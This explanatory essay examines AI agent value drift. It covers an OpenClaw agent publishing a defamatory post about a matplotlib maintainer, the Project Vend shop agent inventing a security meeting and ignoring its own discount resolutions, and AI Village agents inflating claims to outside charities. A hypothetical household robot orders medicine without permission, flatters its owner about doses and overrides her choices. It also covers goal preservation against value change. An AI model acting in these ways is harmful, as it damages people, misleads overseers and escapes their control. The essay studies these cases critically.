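Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. According to the blogger Simon Willison (2026), an AI agent proposed a minor speed improvement, Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The post was about 1,100 words long. Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's public activity in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, published on his blog, The Shamblog. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. It later posted an apology but left the attack online.

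The agent's operator then came forward anonymously. They had set it up on OpenClaw to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and called the project a social experiment. They said most of their messages were five to ten words long, such as "respond how you want", and that they had not ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. When the agent reported complaints, the operator told it to act more professionally. They left the agent running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that they did not explain why.

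The operator also published the agent's identity file, which can be compared with OpenClaw's default file. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the default file from a version released that April. The default in February may have been slightly different.

| Subject | OpenClaw's default file | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|---|
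| Who the agent is | "You're becoming someone." | "Your a scientific programming God!" |
| Disagreement | "You're allowed to disagree" | "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." |
| Acting in public | Ask first when in doubt | No such rule; nearly everything is "fair game" |
| Editing the file | The agent may do so, and should tell the user | The same |

Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. The file lacked a rule from the default version that gave an agent reason to check with its operator before publishing an accusation, and this omission may matter as much as the combative lines. The operator had also told the agent to answer comments without asking.

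### Who made the file combative?

The file ends with an invitation for the agent to update it "as you learn who you are". The operator did not know when two of its lines, headed "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", were added or changed. They also said the agent had spent some time early on at Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. The agent could therefore have picked up a more combative manner there and written it into the file.

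On The Shamblog, Shambaugh listed the possible explanations and estimated their odds. He gave the first two a combined 75%, treating them as the ends of a spectrum.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted alone, following a file the operator had made combative | 75%, shared with the next row | Dated versions of the file, showing the operator's edits |
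| The agent acted alone, after making the file combative itself | Included above | Dated versions of the file, showing the agent's edits |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | Every message the operator sent to the agent |
| A person wrote the attack while posing as an agent | 5% | The model's inputs and outputs |

Much of the evidence for autonomy shows only that a machine did the writing. The agent researched and published long posts faster than a person could have, and the posts had the usual marks of AI prose and a different kind of apostrophe from the operator's own statement. This makes it unlikely that a person wrote them, but they would have looked the same if the operator had typed "hit back at him" at the start. The main evidence that the operator gave no such order is the operator's word, the agent's apology and the absence of further attacks. But the operator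 is anonymous, could have sent messages throughout the 59 hours, and may have invented the published file.

The free-speech line in the file contains the misspelling "ammendment", a small clue that a person typed it rather than a language model. The operator may have written that line and forgotten when, or the agent may have copied it from someone else. The other disputed line contains no similar clue. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely supplied several lines and the agent added or edited others.

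If the operator wrote the combative lines, the agent behaved badly because of how it was set up, but its disposition may well have drifted if it wrote them itself over several weeks and nobody chose the result. Shambaugh asked for the file's history while the operator was still unknown, but the operator later supplied only a single version. The agent's own post about the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me," doesn't settle who wrote the lines.

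The operator had been switching between models from several companies, so the attack might have depended on which model was running that night. Even a complete file history could not rule this out. With the old files and a log of the models, a tester could replay the rejection to copies of the agent, changing only the file or only the model.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists the agent as having "allegedly" published the post. Wilson and colleagues cite the case as documented personality drift, which is a stronger conclusion than Shambaugh's own, since he leaves open how much of the file the agent wrote.

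### Thirteen agents that could not edit their files

Because of this case, Wilson and colleagues did not allow their agents to change their identity files. They put thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week in spring 2026 and started a session about every 20 minutes, for roughly 400 sessions per agent. One agent kept the default setup. Four others had different identity files, four ran on different models, and four had different operating rules and memory settings.

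| What the researchers varied | Average words per post or comment |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the default agent) | 92 |
| Identity file | 9 to 261 |
| Model | 96 to 216 |
| Operating rules and memory | 66 to 93 |

The identity file had the widest effect, though the agent with the shortest average had a file that told it to speak rarely. An agent whose file described a contrarian used about one phrase of disagreement for every three sentences, compared with one for every nine for the default agent. The count included words like "but" and "however", so it is a rough measure of hostility. Still, a combative file evidently can make an agent argumentative within a week, without any self-editing.

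The experiment probably exaggerates the file's influence. At every session, the researchers told the agents with different identity files to engage according to their "SOUL.md personality", but told the agents with different models only to engage with the platform. A reminder every 20 minutes should help keep a character from fading, as reminders did in the experiments on long conversations. Each condition also had only one agent, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

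Among agents instructed to check each action carefully, the one without memory visited eleven communities and the one with memory visited four. Wilson and colleagues suggest that memory creates habits. But the pattern reversed among agents free to act on their own judgement, where the one without memory visited five communities and the one with memory visited eight. With only one agent per condition, these differences may be due to chance. A repeat with several agents per condition would show whether either is real.

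The researchers report averages for the whole week, so their figures can't show whether any agent changed during that time. The experiment also could not test Shambaugh's self-editing explanation, because the identity files were locked. Wilson and colleagues propose a later study that would let agents edit their files over a longer deployment.

### A shopkeeper with a changing job

Longer runs come with more interference. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, and staff from the testing company Andon Labs stocked the shelves. The AI Village, a project by the research group AI Digest, gave agents computers, a shared chat and open-ended goals. Andon Labs also gave four models a radio station each, according to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*.

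| Run | Length | Models | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, first phase | About a month | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Staff bargained with the agent, corrected it and restocked the shop |
| Shop, second phase | Several months, to December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | New tools and instructions; staff stepped in when deals went wrong |
| AI Village | April to December 2025, on weekdays | 19 models, joining and leaving | People joined the chat at first; organisers set goals and sometimes intervened |
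| Radio stations | Six months | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, one per station | Listeners could interact; the company otherwise let the stations run |

On March 31, 2025, the agent running the shop invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional address, and the next morning it said it would wear a blue blazer to deliver goods. After noticing that it was April 1, it wrote in its notes that Anthropic's security staff had met with it and explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place. The agent then returned to normal. Anthropic could not say what had triggered the episode or how the agent recovered.

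An episode of about a day is too short to count as drift, but a visitor who saw the shopkeeper only that morning might have reported a complete change of character. The daughter in the household example, who visits once a month, could make the same mistake if her visit fell on a bad day.

The agent did keep one habit, giving discounts to almost anyone who asked, even after it said it would change. When an employee pointed out that 99% of its customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it resumed them within days.

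During the second phase, discounts fell by about 80% after another agent became chief executive. But Anthropic reported in December that refunds had tripled and store credits had doubled. The new chief executive also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Much of the agents' generosity had taken a form other than discounts, so someone counting only discounts might wrongly conclude that the agents had become stricter.

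Over those months, the shopkeeper also got a newer model, better price information and instructions to check costs before quoting. Its customers had begun to tire of pressing it for deals, so it may have faced less pressure to give discounts. Anthropic says it kept altering the setup, so there was no clean break between the phases. The records show that the shop improved, but not how much of the improvement came from the model's experience rather than from these other changes.

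Some changes for the worse came from conversations between agents rather than with customers. The shopkeeper and its manager sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". They ran on the same underlying model, which may help explain why neither brought the conversation back to business. More forceful instructions eventually stopped these chats. A log of daytime conversations would miss this kind of influence on a robot that talks to other robots while its owner sleeps.

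### Nine months in the AI Village

In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky describes how an agent's record of past failures can shape what it expects. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking while trying to sell goods online. It recorded the failures in its memory as system faults, so it expected the next misclick to be a fault too. It spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped and published a plea for help.

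Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have developed the same pattern. The Village had only one long-running copy of each model, with one memory, so it could not show whether a tendency to expect the worst came from the model, that copy's history, or both.

The radio stations had the same limitation. The Decoder reports that four very different personalities emerged from identical instructions and budgets of $20, but each station also ran a different model. With two stations for each model, Andon Labs could have checked whether stations sharing a model diverged. It has had some opportunity for such comparisons with its vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines and six models, but if each machine had kept a single model throughout, only two would have shared one.

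The Village's saved records are useful for tracing how a belief grew. AI Digest publishes the agents' chats and memories, along with a dated timeline of when models joined or left and when the running hours changed. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, an outside observer, follows one claim through the project. The agents had built a tool to help people check whether they qualified for benefits and offered it to the charity Heifer International, which politely declined.

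The agents treated the reply as evidence that the tool was useful and saved that interpretation for future messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that Heifer was using the tool to check more than 100 million people. Unlike the invented example of mild spice turning into ghost pepper, this exaggeration happened in a deployed system and reached outsiders.

Memory also affected how the agents treated corrections. In a game where some agents were secretly saboteurs, the players voted one agent out after it had a technical failure. The next day, an administrator told them the failure had been real. They acknowledged this but kept their decision, and one later recorded that the excluded agent had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Kozobarich found that summaries often keep a conclusion but drop the doubts attached to it. If the household robot saved the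 daughter's correction as a false accusation, it might trust her less the next time. An agent in the Village did write such a note, but nobody tested whether it later became less willing to accept corrections.

Results in the outside world are a poor measure of these changes. Tekofsky reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* that the agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025 but only $510 in 2026, although they were more capable by then. Fewer people were following the project in 2026, and they could no longer join the chat.

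### How often does it happen?

One case report is enough to prove that something is possible, which is why Tekofsky calls the Village's events existence proofs. Estimating how often such events happen requires knowing how many similar agents ran without trouble, and for how long.

Dividing MJ Rathbun's one attack by the more than 200,000 agents Moltbook listed in spring 2026 would not give a reliable rate for such incidents. Many of those agents may never have edited their identity files or run for more than a few days, and quieter incidents may have gone unreported. Shambaugh recognised that his attacker was an AI agent partly because he already knew OpenClaw, and he had time to investigate. Someone else might have thought an angry stranger wrote the post.

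A few uneventful runs are weak reassurance too. Suppose one home robot in five would drift noticeably within a year. If a maker tested 13 robots independently for that long, the chance of seeing no drift at all would be

0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055

or about one in 18. The maker could easily see none and conclude that the problem was rare.

Trials with robot bodies have so far been different. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Anthropic employees with no robotics expertise worked on set tasks with a four-legged robot. The team that had Claude's help got more done, and faster. A test like this measures what people and a model can do with a robot in a short time. Tracking a robot's conduct for months would require dated messages and memory files like those from the Village, along with recordings from the robot's cameras and joints.

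## How to tell growth from value drift

A tester who has found a lasting change in a robot still has to decide whether the change is good. Growth is a change of disposition that makes an agent better by standards people can defend both before and after the change. Growth can also be value drift, because a change counts as drift if nobody decided on it, even if it improves the agent. For example, a robot could become more patient because of an accident in its notes, and its owner might sensibly keep the change.

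Philosophers have long argued about when a person's new values are an improvement and when they are really her own. Their arguments are relevant to six tests that an owner or maker could apply to a changed agent. It is uncertain how well the tests would work on a robot in a home, because the philosophers mostly had people in mind and the one experiment described below used a fictional character in software.

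### Would the earlier agent approve?

The most cautious test accepts a change only if the agent would have approved of it beforehand. With a robot, a tester can check this by asking a copy frozen on the first day. She tells the copy what the live robot now does when the woman misstates a dose, and asks whether it should do that. The live robot has been thanked for agreeing for nine months, but the copy hasn't, so those months can't have affected the copy's judgement.

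Sometimes the earlier judgement is clearly the better one. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, discusses a man who decides after reflection to stop smoking. He can foresee that craving will sway his judgement, so the decision he made in better conditions should still bind him when the craving comes. A robot that starts out correcting mistakes and then spends months being thanked for agreeing is in a similar position.

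But an agent that consulted only its old values might never acquire new ones. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. One is a tendency to preserve their current goals, because an agent judges any proposed change by the goals it has now. If U measures how well the future meets those goals, the agent should accept new ones only when

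E[U | new goals] > E[U | old goals]

where E is the average over the futures it expects. An agent that wants only paperclips predicts that it would make fewer of them if it had another goal. It therefore refuses the change, even if the other goal is curing disease.

Suppose the household robot at first cared only about finishing errands and later also came to value the woman's company. The table gives invented scores out of 10 for a year with each set of values.

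| | Year with the old values | Year with the new values |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by the old values | 9 | 6 |
| Judged by the new values | 5 | 8 |

Whether we judge the robot by its old values or its new ones, it does better when it holds the values we judge it by. The scores could be the same if it had come to value flattery instead of company, so we can't tell from either row whether the change was growth.

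Robots that run on language models may not pursue goals so single-mindedly, and Omohundro also discusses exceptional systems that would want to modify their own goals. A frozen copy might also err in the other direction and approve of anything the tester describes favourably, so she should ask the question in several ways, including some that make the change sound bad.

Callard raises a related problem about people, adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. Someone learning to love classical music can't yet say exactly what is good about it. If the new value followed from values the learner already held, they would only be working out what those values implied. If it had no connection with those values, it would simply have happened to the learner. Callard answers that people can have an inkling of a value before they fully grasp it. They practise, make mistakes and measure themselves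 against the person they are trying to become, so the earlier self has no special authority over the later one.

The test is fairer if the tester shows the frozen copy the new evidence, such as recordings from the kitchen, before asking for its opinion. She has to choose this evidence carefully, because if the two robots differ only in memory, loading all nine months of notes turns the copy into the live robot, and it will naturally agree. Original recordings and prescriptions are safer than conclusions the live robot has drawn from them.

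### Does the later agent approve?

The tester could instead ask the changed agent whether it endorses its new disposition. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) gives an influential account of this kind of endorsement. People can want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. His unwilling addict wants the drug, but also wants to refrain, and wants to act on the desire to refrain. If he takes the drug anyway, he can say that the craving moved him against his will. A second addict has the same craving but doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt calls anyone without second-order volitions a wanton.

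A tester can also compare what an artificial agent says it should do with what it does, without claiming anything about what it feels. Anthropic's shopkeeper agent, for example, kept giving discounts against its stated aim. If the household robot reorders medicine without asking but says when questioned that it should ask, the tester has good reason to look for a bad note.

The later judge may also deserve more trust than the earlier one, because it has the relevant experience. In *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines that you can become a vampire. All your friends have done it and say it is wonderful, but that no human can understand what it is like. Paul thinks parenthood can be like this too. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* argues that choosing whether to have a child is not rational if the choice is based on imagining what having one would be like.

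The vampires' enthusiasm is poor evidence because becoming a vampire may have changed what they enjoy. Paul gives the example of a woman who loves being child-free and doesn't want children. Suppose all the research shows that she would rate her life far more highly as a parent. To act on that research, she would have to put the preferences of a future self she doesn't want to become ahead of her current ones. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), Paul and Sunstein argue that asking people to judge their own choices gives no single answer in such cases, since they might be happy with either choice.

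For a robot, the same difficulty can be put as a question of evidence. After the later robot approves of its change, the odds that the change was growth are

new odds = old odds × P(approval | growth) / P(approval | value drift)

Suppose a robot would approve of 95% of its changes that were growth. If it would also approve of 95% of those that were value drift, its approval is not evidence either way. If it would approve of only 80% of the drift, its approval raises the odds that a change was growth by a factor of about 1.2, while its disapproval cuts those odds to a quarter. So a tester should take a robot's disapproval seriously but give its approval little weight.

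Frankfurt's account doesn't remove this problem. He accepts that second-order volitions can be capricious or irresponsible, and he holds that when someone commits himself decisively to a desire, no further question remains about whether he wants to want it. But an agent may have no doubts because drift has removed the disposition that used to raise them. If the same notes shape both the robot's orders and its opinion of them, the robot will probably be consistent but could still be wrong.

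### Does the user approve?

The woman has an obvious claim to decide, since the robot works for her in her own home. Her preference settles some questions, such as how much the robot should talk in the evening, because there is no outside standard for them. She may also know things that no test measures, such as whether the robot's reminders make her feel looked after or nagged.

A user's approval doesn't show that an agent has grown if the agent may have drifted towards flattering her. Suppose she would welcome 90% of changes towards flattery but only 60% of changes towards better correction of her mistakes. If those are the only two possibilities, her approval lowers the odds of growth by a third (0.60/0.90 = 2/3), so the tester should worry more when she is happy with the change. OpenAI made a similar mistake with GPT-4o when it gave users' approval more weight than its expert testers'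 unease.

The woman's opinion can still be of some use if her daughter asks better questions. Asking whether she likes the robot mostly measures how pleasant it is. The daughter could instead show her three occasions when she misremembered a dose and the robot agreed, with the pharmacy label beside each one, and ask what she would have wanted it to do. Frankfurt's distinction also applies here, because the woman may want the robot to agree with her at supper but, on reflection, want it to correct her even when she objects. Her instruction on reflection should count for more than her thanks at supper.

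If she knows that the robot praises her singing however it sounds, and she enjoys the praise, that seems to be her business. But her approval can't make a wrong dose safe, so the robot shouldn't treat a request for flattery like a request about her medication.

### Did good reasons cause the change?

Another approach is to look at what caused the change. Growth should come from good reasons or evidence, and a change that came only from pressure or repetition is suspect. One mention of a new prescription is a reason to change the dose, but ten complaints about the old dose are not. Replaying a decision with one memory altered can help identify the cause. If the tester removes the records of the woman's thanks but leaves the medical facts in place, and the robot starts correcting her again, the thanks were probably why it had stopped.

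It is hard to separate evidence from repetition. Forty approved orders are some evidence of what the woman wants. People also acquire good values through practice and influence before they can explain them. The music lover in Callard's example may depend heavily on a teacher, and Callard accepts that major changes of value usually reflect the people around us. Strictly requiring reasons in advance would rule out many of the ways people improve.

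Asking what evidence each repetition adds helps distinguish growth from drift. Forty approvals of the same blood-pressure tablets are good evidence about those tablets but almost no evidence about a new antibiotic. Callard also observes that a learner relies on her helpers less and less, like a child learning to ride a bicycle. A robot that has really learned to speak clearly should keep doing so when the woman stops reminding it, and should do the same for a visitor who is hard of hearing. This check isn't decisive, because a bad habit formed through thanks can also continue after the thanks stop.

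A change with a bad origin can still be good. If a robot stops vacuuming at midnight because a woman shouted at it each time, pressure caused the change, but the change is still an improvement. The history of a change shows how much to trust it before anyone has examined its effects.

### Have the stated limits stayed the same?

Some of these difficulties disappear if the tester judges only whether the robot has kept to its written limits. Its manner and skills may then change freely, so it could tell new jokes or get better at packing a bag, but "Ask before every order" would stay in force until someone with authority changed it. The tester doesn't need a theory of good values to check whether the robot asked. The smoker's resolution also supports this approach because a limit set in advance is most useful when later judgement is likely to come under pressure.

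Developers have begun to publish reference documents of this kind. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. The company also warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document, and promises to be open about departures, for example in its public reports on its models. Outsiders can therefore compare the model with a public standard as well as with its own earlier behaviour.

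Most of the constitution leaves room for judgement, but *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following* reports that it also contains hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. During training, Claude uses the constitution's principles to criticise and revise its own answers, so it corrects itself towards a text that the company has published. Several Claude models contributed to that text, alongside Askell and the other human authors. This process is very different from one agent in one home rewriting its identity file overnight.

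A robot maker can't rely on such a document alone. Anthropic's constitution is for its main general-access models, and the company says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. OpenAI's promise to block a launch over personality problems applies to what the company releases, but a robot's notes can change on any day between releases. The robot's maker therefore also needs rules for what the robot may write about itself.

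Values can drift without crossing any fixed limit. A robot that flatters its owner, for example, breaks no rule unless someone thought to write one. Fixed limits can also be wrong. Taken literally, "Ask before every order" makes the robot ignore the woman's plain statement that it may order her blood-pressure tablets. It would help to write the rule's purpose beside it, which here is that she should decide which medicines come into her home. She could then approve an exception that serves that purpose, and someone other than the robot should enter it in the file.

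### Can people see the change and undo it?

A more modest test is whether people can notice a change and reverse it. They don't have to agree on what good values are, as long as they can correct a mistake once it becomes clear. The maker would keep dated copies of the memory, identity file and weights, and the owner would receive a readable list of what had changed.

However, restoring the robot's old note takes a minute but doesn't reverse what the robot has already done, such as leading the woman to take a wrong dose. The person who can undo the change may also have come to like it, or may never notice it because it happened in small steps. If Ru's theory of identity discontinuity is right, the restored robot may even seem like another stranger to the woman.

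These objections show that reversibility is not evidence of growth, though it does make it safer to try a change that might be growth. Before the trial, the owner and maker should write down how long it will last, what would count as failure and who will decide. If the possible harm is permanent, as with medicine, the robot should need approval before it acts, even if the note is easy to edit afterwards.

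### A procedure that tests a change before accepting it

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergi-PersonaOS*, built software that combines several of these ideas. It stores an agent's lasting character separately from its state at a given moment, so one angry reply doesn't produce an angry character. The lasting part has three layers. One holds general traits, another holds needs, values, goals and strategies, and the third holds the agent's life story. A change to any of them has to go through a review:

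1. The system gathers the original events, counting repeated summaries of one event only once.
2. It compares possible explanations. The agent may have reacted to a situation or a particular relationship, used a strategy that suited the occasion, or changed in a lasting way.
3. If the situation and the existing character explain the behaviour, nothing changes. If rival explanations remain, the system waits for more evidence.
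4. Otherwise it drafts a narrow revision that states what will change, where it applies and which events support it.
5. It runs the old and revised versions from the same memories through the same situations, including some where the revision should have no effect.
6. If the revision passes, the system adopts it between turns of the conversation and keeps the old version on record.

The system chooses between explanations by checking whether the behaviour is consistent over time, whether it is specific to one situation, and whether others would react the same way. Larger revisions also need more evidence. Working well with one classmate may justify a new approach to that classmate, but it doesn't show that the agent has become more outgoing.

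The evaluation used dialogue from all 141 episodes of the television comedy *Young Sheldon*. The starting character came from the 22 episodes of the first season, and the system reviewed it after each of the other six seasons. It revised the character all six times, matching reference decisions that the same language model had produced separately. A procedure that accepted every change would have matched them equally well, so the evaluation did not test whether the system can reject a change.

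Fu and colleagues then wrote new situations to see whether each revision changed the character's behaviour. A score of 1 means a reply fully showed the intended change.

| Season | Evidence for the revision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Consistent across episodes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Limited | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| 4 | Consistent across episodes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Limited | 0.82 | 0.87 |
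| 6 | Limited | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 7 | Limited | 0.34 | 0.65 |

The revisions produced an average gain of 0.23, but the two with consistent evidence made no measurable difference because the character already behaved that way. Every revision that changed behaviour was based on a single episode or on only partly consistent evidence. This may be a general problem for such procedures, since a new disposition usually has less history behind it than an old one.

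Whether a change counts as growth can depend on the reason for it, as the third-season revision shows. In one test, Sheldon's mother is too upset to drive him to university classes and asks him to suspend his academic activities. The old version argues with her, while the revised version accepts the situation for now but still puts its case. Two episodes supported this change, but the review found that Sheldon's response could have come from attachment to a routine in one and fear of his mother's authority in the other. The system narrowed the revision and accepted it, which seems more lenient than its rule about waiting. Sheldon would behave the same way in the test whether he had matured and understood his mother's difficulty or had only learned to submit out of fear.

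Ordinary replies hardly changed. Overall ratings were 4.48 out of 5 for the full system and 4.45 for a version that kept its first-season character throughout. One language model performed every step, including the judging, and no people rated the results. The evaluation also includes no separate score for situations where a revision should have had no effect, so the size of any side effects is unknown.

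For the household robot, such a review would probably have caught the bad note about orders, because the original conversation mentioned only one medicine. But it might well have approved a sycophantic revision such as "agree with her about her tablets", because the system checks whether evidence supports a change and whether the change works as described. The woman's thanks would supply plenty of evidence, the scope would be narrow, and the revised robot would behave as intended. To prevent that revision, a person would have to mark the instruction to correct medical mistakes as one the robot can't edit.

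### Verdicts on the household robot

The table applies the tests to the three changes from the opening example, assuming that the notes and conversations are as described so far and that the robot's increased agreement includes agreeing with the woman when she is wrong about medicine.

| Test | Talks less | Orders any medicine without asking | Accepts her mistakes about medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
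| The earlier robot approves | Doubtful, since keeping her company was part of its job | No | No |
| The later robot approves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The woman approves | Probably | Probably, until a wrong order arrives | Probably |
| Good reasons caused it | Only partly; her short answers may have had other causes | For the blood-pressure tablets only | No |
| The limits stayed fixed | Yes | No | No |
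| People can see and undo it | Yes | The note, but not every result | The note, but the mistakes are hard to notice |

Talking less is probably a harmless drift in manner, if the microphone works. The tests disagree because the first-day robot had a reason to keep talking and the woman may now prefer quiet. Her short answers in the spring aren't enough to show that she does, since she could have been tired. It would be better to test this than to argue about it, by having the robot return to its old level of conversation for two weeks and then letting her choose. If she still prefers quiet, the robot is talking less by her choice, and the change no longer counts as drift.

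The woman clearly permitted the robot to order her blood-pressure tablets without asking, so someone decided on that change and it isn't drift. The tests still conflict, because ordering the tablets this way breaks the letter of "Ask before every order". Her permission should prevail, since the rule exists to protect her right to decide. She or her daughter should add the exception to the file, and it should lapse when the prescription changes. For every other medicine, the change is value drift. The robot gives her consent less weight than before, and its only reason is a note that misreports what she said, so it should go back to asking.

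Accepting her mistakes about medicine is also value drift, and the clearest case of the three. It passes two of the tests because the later robot and the woman approve of it, but their approval tells us the least about sycophancy. The first-day robot's objection deserves more weight here than it did over conversation, because everyone involved can still defend the standard behind it, that she should take the right dose. The robot should go back to correcting her, perhaps more gently. If it also agrees more often because it now makes fewer mistakes about her family and routines, that change is growth in skill and worth keeping. The tester can separate the two by making true and false remarks about medicine and about her family and routines.

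### A robot that has seen a fall

Suppose in the seventh month the woman slips in the kitchen while the robot is watching. She is bruised but recovers. Afterwards the robot clears the floor every evening and listens for her when she is in the bathroom. It also refuses to fetch the step stool, tells her to sit down several times a day, and messages her daughter whenever the woman is slow to answer.

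This change has a much better origin than the drift towards agreement, because the robot was responding to a real danger it had seen. The first-day robot might object to the fussing, but it has never seen her fall. The tester can show it the recording and ask again, though even then its answer would depend on how it weighed her safety against her independence.

One fall is still limited evidence about the risk of another. Suppose the maker gave the robot a starting estimate equivalent to one fall in three years of observation, or 0.33 falls a year. After nine months in the house and one actual fall, the estimate becomes

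(1 + 1) / (3 + 0.75) ≈ 0.53 falls a year

That 60% increase could justify keeping the floor clear and paying some extra attention, but hardly watching her every move. Even if the robot retrieves the memory of the fall every morning, it has still seen only one fall. Fu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which life events had only small average associations with personality change in people, so their system must explicitly assess what even a major event should change.

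The woman's opinion is better evidence about protectiveness than it was about flattery, because protectiveness doesn't work by pleasing her. If she welcomes it, that is some evidence that it helps. If she complains, she may be underestimating the danger, but she may also be right that the robot has started to run her life. Her daughter, who worries from a distance, will probably like the new behaviour more than she does. The daughter's approval is also biased, because she is reassured without having to live with the restrictions.

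Clearing the floor and listening for a fall are growth. They make the robot better at a job it already had and take nothing from the woman, provided she knows it is listening and doesn't mind. Refusing to fetch the stool and reporting slow answers to her daughter are value drift, because the robot has begun to put its estimate of her safety above her decisions and nobody gave it that authority. Good evidence prompted the change, but that evidence doesn't justify all of it.

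The robot should sometimes protect her without her permission at the time. If she is on the floor and doesn't respond, it should call for help. She can agree to that in advance, as the smoker does with his resolution. She might also ask the robot to keep reminding her about the handrail even when she snaps at it, because on reflection she wants to use it. The stool is a harder case because if she understands the risk and still wants it, she has a strong claim to have it, though her daughter may reasonably disagree. The robot could offer to fetch what is on the high shelf instead.
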